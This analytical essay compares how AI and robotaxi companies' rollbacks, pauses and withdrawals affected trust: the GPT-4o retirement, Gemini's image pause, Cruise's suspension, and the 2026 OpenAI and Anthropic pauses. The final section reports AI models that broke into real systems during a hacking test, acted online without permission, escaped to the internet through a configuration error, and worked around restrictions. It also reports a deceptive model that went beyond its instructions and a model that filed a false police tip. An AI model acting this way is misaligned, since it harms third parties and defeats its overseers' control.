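On 7 August, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and cut off most users' access to GPT-4o, which had been the default model for 451 days. The company wanted to replace ChatGPT's cluttered menu of models with a router, software that picks a suitable model for each question. No incident had prompted the change. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

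Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* calls the reaction to GPT-4o's removal the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history. Some users wrote as if a person had died, but many complaints were practical. GPT-5 gave shorter answers, and one Reddit user, quoted by Willison, wrote that "not all of us need a pro coding model" and that some relied on GPT-4o for creative work, roleplay and emotional nuance.

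OpenAI gave way quickly. TechRadar's *So many ChatGPT users have said they're missing the older GPT-4o model* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 8 August that Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o. By 12 August it was back for paying users generally. In a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025), Altman conceded that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on "was a mistake". Asked at a dinner with reporters whether he had felt any grief over GPT-4o himself, he said, "I had not an ounce of that."

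Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, promised to tell people in advance if OpenAI ever retired the model. *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* reports this promise and his statement that ChatGPT use had risen since the launch. Altman said that revenue from the API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models, had roughly doubled in 48 hours.

Both figures come from the company and count all users, including people who came to try the new model, so they can't show how many users left. The anger was real but limited to a small share of users. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by then, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, so tens of thousands of people could have cancelled in disgust without making a visible difference.

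### Switching models in mid-conversation, September 2025

On 26 August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had acted as a "suicide coach". The same day the company published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which refers to "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. In it, OpenAI admits that the model's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so ChatGPT might point to a crisis line at first but, many messages later, give an answer that it should not.

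A week later OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a remedy. The system would pass some conversations, such as those where it detected signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models take longer to answer and follow safety rules more reliably.

In late September, people who had chosen GPT-4o found that a different model was answering some of their messages. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Turley explained that OpenAI was testing the new system, which switched models for one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. He said the system applied to "sensitive and emotional topics", a much broader category than acute distress. Those topics could make up most of the conversation for someone who used GPT-4o as a companion.

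This seemed the mildest of OpenAI's interventions that summer and autumn, since GPT-4o stayed available and most messages still reached it, but users reacted badly. Belanger (2025), in *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage, "Treat us like adults"*, traces the sequence from the lawsuit to the rerouting and the complaint in her title. *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* reports the same objection, that the company was giving adults a worse service by treating them like children. OpenAI had announced the plan in a blog post on 2 September, but a short notice in the conversation would have shown a user on 27 September why her chatbot had just changed its tone, which the post did not.

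Some users may have objected to being switched at all, whatever the reason. The response to GPT-5's ordinary router, which had nothing to do with safety, hints at this. OpenAI rolled the router back after about four months, and The Decoder cites an unnamed source who said it had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day. The Decoder attributes the drop to users preferring speed to smarter answers, so it may reflect impatience more than distrust.

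### The retirement, February 2026

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) gave two reasons: newer models offered the warmth and customisation people had asked for, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. The announcement does not mention an incident. OpenAI was also facing lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health, a number of which a court later coordinated into one Californian proceeding. These lawsuits were another possible motive for dropping the model, but nothing published shows that they affected the decision.

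The 0.1% figure makes the loss look smaller than it was. Only paying customers could choose GPT-4o, so the share among people who had the choice must have been higher. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) converts the figure to about 100,000 people by assuming 100 million daily users. That assumption seems low for a service that had 700 million weekly users the summer before, and the true number could be several times larger. These people had also stayed with the model through the events since August.

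Users got fifteen days' notice of GPT-4o's second removal. After the first, Altman had pledged "plenty of notice" (TechBriefly, 2026). Whether fifteen days is plenty depends on what a user has built on the model. Business and education customers could keep GPT-4o inside their custom chatbots until 3 April. In May 2026, OpenAI gave longer notice for two other models, announcing their retirements 30 and 90 days ahead.

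Some users tried to recreate GPT-4o for themselves through the API, which OpenAI had said in January would not change for the time being. But the API version that matched the one in ChatGPT disappeared on 17 February, four days after OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The most recent fixed version still available dates from November 2024.

### What the protesters objected to

People campaigned to save GPT-4o under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts on X from the campaign's first days, 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or similar tasks, and 6% did both. More than half fitted none of the study's ten categories. One person who used the model as a partner in a creative business called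 losing it without notice "a huge blow". Another told Altman that this was a "really great way to lose our trust forever".

Lai also looked at what might have turned private disappointment into protest. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, such as consent or a say in decisions, compared with 14.9% of the others. Among posts with coercive words like "forced" or "imposed", the share was 51.6%, though that is only 16 of 31 posts. The language of grief showed no reliable difference. Lai concludes that the way OpenAI made the change, leaving people no option, mattered in its own right.

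This is plausible, and it fits how quickly the mood changed once OpenAI restored the option. But the two measures are not fully independent, because someone who writes that a company forced a change on them is already close to writing about rights, even if the researchers used separate word lists for the two. Lai presents the result as an association, not proof of a cause.

A much larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), covers the period from the first removal to the weeks after the retirement. It collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to GPT-4o, sorted the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify.

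| Posts with #keep4o, August 2025 to March 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| **Main theme, among all classifiable posts** | |
| How OpenAI handled the matter, and trust in it | 15.3% |
| Personal experiences with GPT-4o | 14.9% |
| Other models or ways to move to them | 2.3% |
| **Demands, among the 27,560 posts that made any** | |
| That OpenAI explain itself or take responsibility | 46.3% |
| That it restore or keep GPT-4o | 42.1% |
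| That it stop interfering with the model's behaviour | 20.9% |
| Compensation or other redress | 1.1% |

More posts demanded an explanation or an admission of responsibility than demanded access to the model, as one would expect if the response itself had become a grievance. The demands to stop interfering included objections to the September rerouting, so even a measure that addressed a real danger became part of the dispute. It did not help that in November 2025 an OpenAI employee wrote publicly that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon.

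The exact ranking deserves little weight. The gap between the top two themes is tiny, 23% of the posts fitted no theme, and nobody has yet checked how reliably the model sorted themes or demands. Wu has checked only the coding of people's reasons for wanting GPT-4o, using 200 posts, and found moderate to fairly good agreement.

Posting peaked higher around the retirement in February than it had in August, so two weeks' notice did not produce a quieter protest than no notice. But by February the campaign had had six months to organise, and its members knew they were unlikely to win a second time. Longer notice might have helped people move their work elsewhere without making them less angry.

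A bigger limitation is that both studies selected posts by a protest slogan, which people who preferred GPT-5 had no reason to use. The posts can show why protesters were angry, but not what share of ChatGPT's users trusted OpenAI less in September than in July. Wu's collection also begins after the April rollback, so it can't be used to compare the protests with the reaction to that rollback. A separate study, *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), suggests that the grief was not limited to English speakers. A Japanese user in its sample had "cried all morning" and begged for the earlier model back.

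### Whether the attachment was part of the harm

Some researchers see the protest as a reason to withdraw the model, because they consider users' attachment to it a safety problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its removal. The paper interprets the campaign as grief over a broken attachment rather than a judgement that the newer models were less capable.

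The April update gives this view some support. The people who tried the flattering version liked it, which persuaded OpenAI to release it, but the company soon considered it harmful. Users' approval is therefore weak evidence that a model is good for them. This also applies to the GPT-4o that users wanted restored in August, although it was not the April version.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or about a million of its 700 million weekly users. Clinicians also compared answers from GPT-4o and an updated GPT-5 in deliberately difficult conversations. GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesirable answers to people who seemed emotionally reliant on the chatbot, and 52% fewer in conversations about self-harm and suicide.

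OpenAI defined what counted as undesirable while defending itself in court, and the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Even so, these problems are unlikely to explain all of a difference this large. If the difference is roughly right, keeping GPT-4o available harmed vulnerable people who were not campaigning to keep it, so counting #keep4o posts would miss that harm.

But some users said the model had helped them, including one in Lai's sample who credited it with saving them from anxiety and depression. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that isolated or neurodivergent people could benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot. She also expected some users to grieve much as they would for a friend.

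The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI should have kept GPT-4o, but the removal of August 2025 looks bad on either view. If users' attachment to the model was healthy, the company took away something valuable to simplify its menu. If the attachment was a harmful dependence, the company ended it overnight, without warning, for the people least able to cope. On the second view, such a model should be withdrawn gradually, with help for those who struggle. Rerouting the most worrying conversations was closer to that than either removal was.

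### Google's pause on images of people, 2024

Google had faced a more visible fault the year before. In February 2024 it added a feature to its Gemini chatbot for creating images of people, then switched it off within three weeks, after Gemini had portrayed people of color as Nazis and US Founding Fathers, among other things. Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, explained the causes on 23 February in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players, say, would not produce only one ethnicity, but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. He added that the model had also become far too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

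The pause covered only images of people. Gemini still answered questions, and Google's search engine and other products were unaffected. Raghavan apologised and promised extensive testing before the feature returned, but gave no date.

Google took six months to bring back Gemini's images of people, a return covered in Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (28 August 2024). The restored feature used a newer image model, Imagen 3, and would not produce photorealistic images of identifiable people or any images of minors. Google offered it first to paying subscribers, in English, and its *New in Gemini* described this as early access from which the company would learn. People with free accounts waited until February 2025, about a year after the pause began, and the first of them to get it seem to have been English-speaking users in the United States.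 9to5Google reported that Gemini had until then told free users to subscribe if they wanted images of people.

No survey appears to have measured whether the pause affected trust in Google. Fox News interviewed people in the street after the controversy, and many said they would not rely on an AI chatbot for answers, but they were reacting to the faulty images rather than to the pause. Much later, *AI Trusted Less Than Social Media and Airlines, With Grok Placing Last* reported that Gemini scored 76 out of 100 in an American customer satisfaction index and ChatGPT 73. Those scores make severe, lasting damage unlikely, but they cannot show whether the pause helped or hurt, because so much else about both products had changed by then. There is also no published count of how many people stopped using Gemini because of the pause.

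No users are known to have campaigned for Google to restore Gemini's old feature for generating images of people. The faults in the pictures were obvious, so Google had little need to defend the pause. The feature had also been available for only three weeks, too short a time for people to build their work or private lives around it. Google had no older version to return to, because Gemini had not made images of people before February. Switching the feature off returned users to what they had a month earlier, much as OpenAI's rollback did.

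ChatGPT also stayed online when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a model it considered better, but people who had a settled way of working or talking with GPT-4o had to start again. Keeping a service running is evidently not enough if the part people depend on is gone. The return of GPT-4o calmed the protest in August.

OpenAI rolled back a version that had existed for less than a week, but the one it removed had been the default for 451 days. This difference in age may by itself explain the different reactions, so the two cases don't show that rollbacks are safe for trust and removals are not. If OpenAI had noticed the flattery only after a year, when millions of people had grown fond of it, a rollback might have caused its own #keep4o campaign.

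## The suspension and recall of Cruise's robotaxis, 2023

OpenAI and Google carried on much as before after their rollbacks and pauses, but Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), did not recover. In October 2023 one of its driverless cars dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco. By the end of the month, California had suspended the company's permits and Cruise had stopped its driverless service nationwide. GM gave up on robotaxis the following year. Cruise had also failed to mention the dragging to most of the officials it briefed, and that omission may have damaged trust in the company more than either the collision or the state's response did.

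### From the collision to the closure

At about 9:30pm on 2 October, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian who had stepped into the road against a red light. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles per hour. The Nissan's driver fled, and the police considered that driver most at fault. By Cruise's count, its cars had until then driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. Most of these details come from an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

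On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, immediately suspended Cruise's permits. The suspension had no end date, according to the DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), but Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. Two days later the company paused its driverless service in other states too, where California had no authority. Hull and Welch (2023) reported in *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* that the company wanted to "earn public trust".

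In December 2023, Cruise cut 24% of its jobs and parted with much of its senior leadership. It restarted supervised driving on 14 May 2024, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024). On 10 December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would no longer fund robotaxis.

### What the recall corrected

In the United States, a recall is mainly a legal filing in which a maker tells the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that a product has a safety defect and explains how it will fix the defect. A software defect can be fixed with an update, so Cruise's cars didn't need to go back to a garage. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers 950 copies of its driving software. Cruise or GM owned every car, so there were no customers to notify.

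The defect was in the subsystem that detects a collision and selects the car's response. Pulling out of traffic is often the right response. On 2 October the subsystem misclassified the impact as a collision from the side, and the car pulled over when it should have stayed still. Cruise warned that this could happen again if a pedestrian was low on the ground in front of a car. With the updated software, the car would have stayed where it was. Cruise had already installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless ones before they returned to service.

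Cruise filed this recall after the suspension and the pause, so passengers lost no service because of it. An earlier recall had done the company little visible harm. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) describes a collision with a city bus on 23 March 2023, which the company reported to NHTSA the next day. On 3 April it recalled 300 copies of the software, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). In August the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides, authorised Cruise and its rival Waymo to run driverless cars in San Francisco, as the local broadcaster KQED reported. A collision and a recall therefore did not have to end in a suspension, although hitting a bus is far less alarming than dragging a person.

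### What Cruise disclosed, and to whom

At 3:45am on 3 October, an engineer posted in an internal channel that the car seemed to have moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's briefings began. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole incident at the briefings, then wait for questions.

| Audience | What Cruise told or showed them | When they received or saw the full video |
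|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Played the video on 3 October over a poor connection and did not mention the dragging | Unclear |
| NHTSA | Played a video on 3 October that cut out before the dragging, and did not mention it | The same afternoon |
| DMV | Did not mention the dragging on 3 October; the two sides dispute what the video showed | 13 October |
| CPUC | Did not mention the dragging in a phone call on 3 October | 19 October |
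| City transport, police and fire officials | Played the full video repeatedly on 3 October and confirmed the movement when asked | During the meeting |
| Reporters | Showed a video that stopped before the Cruise car hit the woman | Not from Cruise in the first days |

In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) wrote that the footage it saw at a briefing on 3 October ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the car's second movement from another agency. Most of the Cruise employees at the briefing remembered playing the full video, although the connection kept failing. A search of the presenter's computer did not settle which account was right. Nobody claims that Cruise pointed out the dragging. According to notes from a preparatory meeting earlier that morning, one of Cruise's lawyers had called the second movement the "biggest issue candidly". She also attended the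 DMV briefing.

Cruise's written reports to NHTSA were also incomplete. The agency required a description of what happened before, during and after a crash, but Cruise left the dragging out of its reports of 3 and 10 October. A paralegal had drafted the first and filed the second without any lawyer reviewing it. Cruise included the dragging in its third report, on 3 November, after GM had pressed for this.

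Cruise told reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the woman. The employees who wrote this just after midnight believed it, but the company was still repeating the statement that afternoon. When a Forbes reporter asked about the dragging on 5 October, Cruise decided not to reply, hoping to avoid more coverage. Forbes published the story the next day. Cruise described the dragging in a blog post on 24 October, about 20 minutes after the DMV announced the suspension.

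Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find enough evidence that anyone had meant to mislead them. It would have made little sense to hide a video from the DMV while sending it to NHTSA. The firm read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. It also worked for both Cruise and GM. Smith (2024) noted that its report described Cruise's internal discussions at length but left out GM's.

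Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, which is hard to reconcile with the law firm's conclusion. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* announced a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold off on a charge while the company keeps to agreed terms. The charge was providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. The admission does not prove that the employees who briefed the DMV were lying, but it makes an innocent explanation of the whole affair much less convincing.

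### Collision, suspension or concealment

The collision immediately damaged Cruise's reputation. It led to 165 press reports and more than 2,500 social media mentions, more coverage than any earlier Cruise incident. The first reports blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. But the DMV let Cruise carry passengers for another three weeks, and in mid-October the company still hoped for approval of a larger fleet.

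On 3 October, though, the DMV thought the accident was milder than it was. Cruise had left out the most dangerous thing its car had done, so the department learned of the danger and the omission together, and it cited both when it suspended the permits. It might have acted on 3 October if it had known everything.

There is some reason to doubt that the dragging alone would have brought an immediate suspension. The DMV received the full video on 13 October but left the cars on the road for another eleven days. NHTSA had the video the day after the collision and opened an investigation on 16 October, which also covered three other incidents, but Cruise's cars kept running. Neither delay is conclusive, since agencies need time to build a case and NHTSA has different powers from the DMV.

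The officials' anger was mostly about the briefing. At a meeting on 16 October, a DMV representative accused Cruise of having "misled" the department, and a Highway Patrol official said afterwards that his colleagues felt "punked". Three authorities later made Cruise pay, in each case over what it had failed to report:

- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*.
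- Federal prosecutors obtained $500,000 under the agreement over the false record.
- The CPUC fined the company $112,500 in a settlement, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

Concealment also made it harder for the DMV to choose a milder response. The department could have demanded the software fix and let the cars keep driving, but it would have had to rely on Cruise for information about how well the fix worked. It also wanted Cruise to explain why it had not shared complete data at the start before it would restore the permits, so a software fix alone would not have been enough.

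Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". That verdict deserves some caution because the firm's assignment excluded the safety of the cars, so it could blame managers, many of whom had already left, but not the technology. The timing still supports the firm's view. Officials were already furious a week before the suspension, so the suspension can't have caused their distrust.

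The suspension stopped Cruise's driverless business in California and put its plans to expand there on hold. It probably also lowered the public's opinion of the company, because people who had missed the Forbes story now learned about the dragging and the omission. But what they learned was true, so collateral distrust seems small here compared with the distrust Cruise had earned.

Cruise had a more promising option from the start. On 3 October its engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and his chief operating officer decided that the evidence didn't justify it, given the cars' overall record. Vogt called the accident an extremely rare event. Cruise didn't voluntarily pause service until 26 October, when it was trying to win back trust it had already lost. The same pause on 3 October, with a frank account of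 the dragging, would have meant three more weeks without rides, but it might have saved the company's relationship with the DMV.

The closure is weaker evidence of lost trust. GM cited the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. It had spent nearly $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, according to IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*. In June 2023, GM's chief executive was still forecasting $50 billion in Cruise revenue by 2030 (Insurance Journal, 2023). GM did not mention the collision or the suspension in its announcement, though falling behind for more than a year must have made the competition look worse. Whether Cruise stayed open might also have depended on its owner's patience, with or without the accident.

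### Waymo and the question of spillover

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, ran driverless cars in the same city under the same regulators. The DMV's order of October 2023 applied only to Cruise, so Waymo could keep operating. Some people tried to extend the consequences to Waymo. In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu applauded the suspension and called on the CPUC to reverse the unlimited expansion of driverless cars in general. But he was repeating an earlier demand, much as European politicians did after the Fable 5 order, and opposition to robotaxis had been growing before the suspension.

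Any harm Cruise's disgrace did to Waymo's reputation did not stop Waymo from growing. By November 2026, Waymo had a fleet of roughly 4,000 and was operating in 15 American cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Operating at that scale takes permits and many willing passengers, so many people had accepted robotaxis. But we can't tell from this growth how many others refused to ride in one, or whether Waymo would have grown faster if a Cruise car had never hit anybody. Waymo may also have gained from losing a competitor.

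Waymo also issued recalls while its cars kept running. In June 2026 it recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because their software could fail to recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). The rest of its service continued. The recall was its fourth in 28 months, according to WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026).

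On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another appeared to try to get around a Highway Patrol traffic break, in which officers slow or stop the traffic behind them. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways. The DMV's spokesman said that Waymo had already made corrections after similar incidents in May (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide, though only five of its operating areas had offered it (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

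The DMV let Waymo keep most of its business, but in 2023 it had stopped all of Cruise's driverless business in the state. Waymo's candour may be part of the reason, since the spokesman complained about how its cars drove and not about anything the company had hidden. A simpler reason is that Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the construction zone. Another is that the DMV could keep Waymo's cars away from freeway construction by keeping them off freeways, whereas Cruise's fault could have recurred on any street with a pedestrian.

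Later in November, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where people direct traffic. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* puts the number of vehicles at 3,871. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, puts it at 4,488 and counts 11 entries into closed lanes. At the end of the month, Waymo still had no final fix for the closed lanes, and its cars were staying off the freeways.

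## The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their work, mostly ones that customers never see. No one had ordered them to, whereas Cruise paused its driverless service after California had suspended its permits. News reports called nearly all of the 2026 stoppages pauses, although the companies had stopped very different things.

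An AI company builds a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for good answers and completed tasks. Testers look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, employees start using the model in their work, and eventually the company releases it to customers. The company can halt one of these stages while the others continue.

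| Announced | Company | What it stopped | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models | An attack by its models on another company, and a coming model's hacking ability |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model was deceptive and exceeded its instructions |
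| 9 October | Anthropic | Live internet access in internal evaluations | Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | A higher standard of safety, not an incident |
| 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Filters against misuse were not good enough |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Full internal use of one frontier model | More time for testing and monitoring |

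None of these measures withdrew a model that customers already had.

### The incidents

In July, OpenAI models taking an internal test of hacking skills broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Liu (2026), in *OpenAI pauses frontier model training for two weeks* (translated title), writes that Anthropic disclosed three intrusions by its own models later that month. In early August, Liu adds, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the newest models of both companies had acted on the internet without permission during a routine test.

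The incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September were milder. Over the summer, its agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had been searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes one case in which agents found public Securities and Exchange Commission information and posted it elsewhere online without being told to. In another, agents found keys to the Department of Education's data but collected only public information. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack one of the department's websites. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

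Anthropic reported on 9 October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, one model had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a police website in Philadelphia, which marked it as spam. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. The Philadelphia police complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report the false tip.

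### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's first slowdown came in the summer, when it paused reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might cross the company's threshold for "critical" hacking ability. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* adds that the largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued. Sam Altman expected the next release to go ahead soon and only later ones to be delayed.

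The September pause went further. OpenAI announced it on Friday 25 September, a few hours after disclosing the incidents on government websites, and promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The timing made those incidents look like the reason for the pause. A month later, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported a different reason, which was that a research model had exploited a configuration error in September to get limited internet access. Both may have influenced the decision, but people who followed the story only in September could easily have misunderstood what had alarmed the company.

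Training and internal use restarted on 1 October, six days after the announcement, according to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI has resumed frontier AI training* (translated title). OpenAI explained the restart on 23 October. By then it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The main visible change was that frontier models could no longer reach the internet during training, which KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* also reports. Cutting that connection would not have taken long. On 22 October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several gaps in OpenAI's internal systems, though they had examined the monitoring as it stood in July.

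OpenAI separately decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It confirmed the decision on 28 September, after the Wall Street Journal broke the story. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, calls this a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, writes that OpenAI would not release the model at all. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks. It also showed high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking with the user.

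### What Anthropic's November pause covered

Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's measures on 30 November in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and reporters gave conflicting accounts of them. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a halt to general release. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported a delay in training. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) combined the two accounts and applied the six-week delay to the public release.

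Anthropic delayed training and paused releases in separate decisions. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph in which Amodei writes that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. According to the passage about release, which Johnson quotes, Anthropic had also "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. The passage doesn't give the number of weeks. The two decisions must concern different models, since Anthropic could not have been about to release a model it had not begun to train. Amodei also mentions a third measure, a delay in letting employees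 make full use of a frontier model.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) treated the decisions separately and reported Amodei's statement that no incident had prompted the training delay. Strictly speaking, the delay was therefore not a response to an AI incident, although the summer's events had made such a step much easier to justify. If trust in Anthropic changed as a result, the announcement must have caused it, because there was no new failure for people to react to.

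### Investors and the share price

Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened that day, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). They closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45. A fall would have been less surprising, because delaying a product normally costs a company money.

Investors may have thought that a careful company was less likely to suffer a disaster, or another government shutdown like that of Fable 5. They may also have taken the essay as a hint that the next models would be extremely powerful, or hoped that rivals would slow down too. Rumours that spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI may also have affected the share price. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought them exaggerated. One day's trading in a stock that had been on the market for less than two weeks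 is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

Even a rise that the pause alone had caused would be a weak measure of public trust. A share price depends on what investors expect the company to earn, and those with the most money influence it most. People who use Claude every day or are frightened of it don't affect the price unless they trade the shares. Investors can also think a company is reckless and still buy its shares because its products sell. On 19 November, when Anthropic's record $81 billion share offering reached the market, more than 100 people were protesting outside its headquarters.

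There is less evidence about OpenAI's investors. Liu reported in August that some were disappointed because revenue had grown only 18% from the first quarter to the second, far less than Anthropic's, while the operating loss had risen from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Those complaints were about sales, and there is no sign that investors objected to the pause.

### Scientists, safety advocates and officials

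Independent scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly approved of holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, but did not want OpenAI to make such decisions alone. Andrea Baronchelli, a complex systems researcher at City St George's in London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and found it "peculiar that we even debate this". He added that OpenAI had not published enough to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford wanted independent oversight. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield thought that slowing down was beside the point and that governments should set enforceable limits. A handful of comments to a press office can't represent scientists in general, but most of these scientists endorsed the decision without putting much trust in OpenAI.

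Safety advocates were less satisfied. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, considered Anthropic's measures a step in the right direction but wanted a pause in AI research and an international agreement to slow down (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). According to its model, the six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of the company's research would continue. Anthropic's other experiment, waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, would do more, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up.

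These figures are very uncertain, and the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. The figures also measure only how much later dangerous abilities would arrive. Amodei's main reason for the delay was to make the weights harder to steal and the model better aligned, and six weeks of that work could help a lot even if dangerous abilities arrived almost as soon as they would have without the delay.

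Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called Anthropic's standard "still woefully inadequate". Several prominent safety researchers had already broken with the company in the preceding months, and a coalition had declared just before the share offering that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The pause didn't cause this distrust, but it did little to remove it, since these critics wanted the company to slow down far more than it had offered to.

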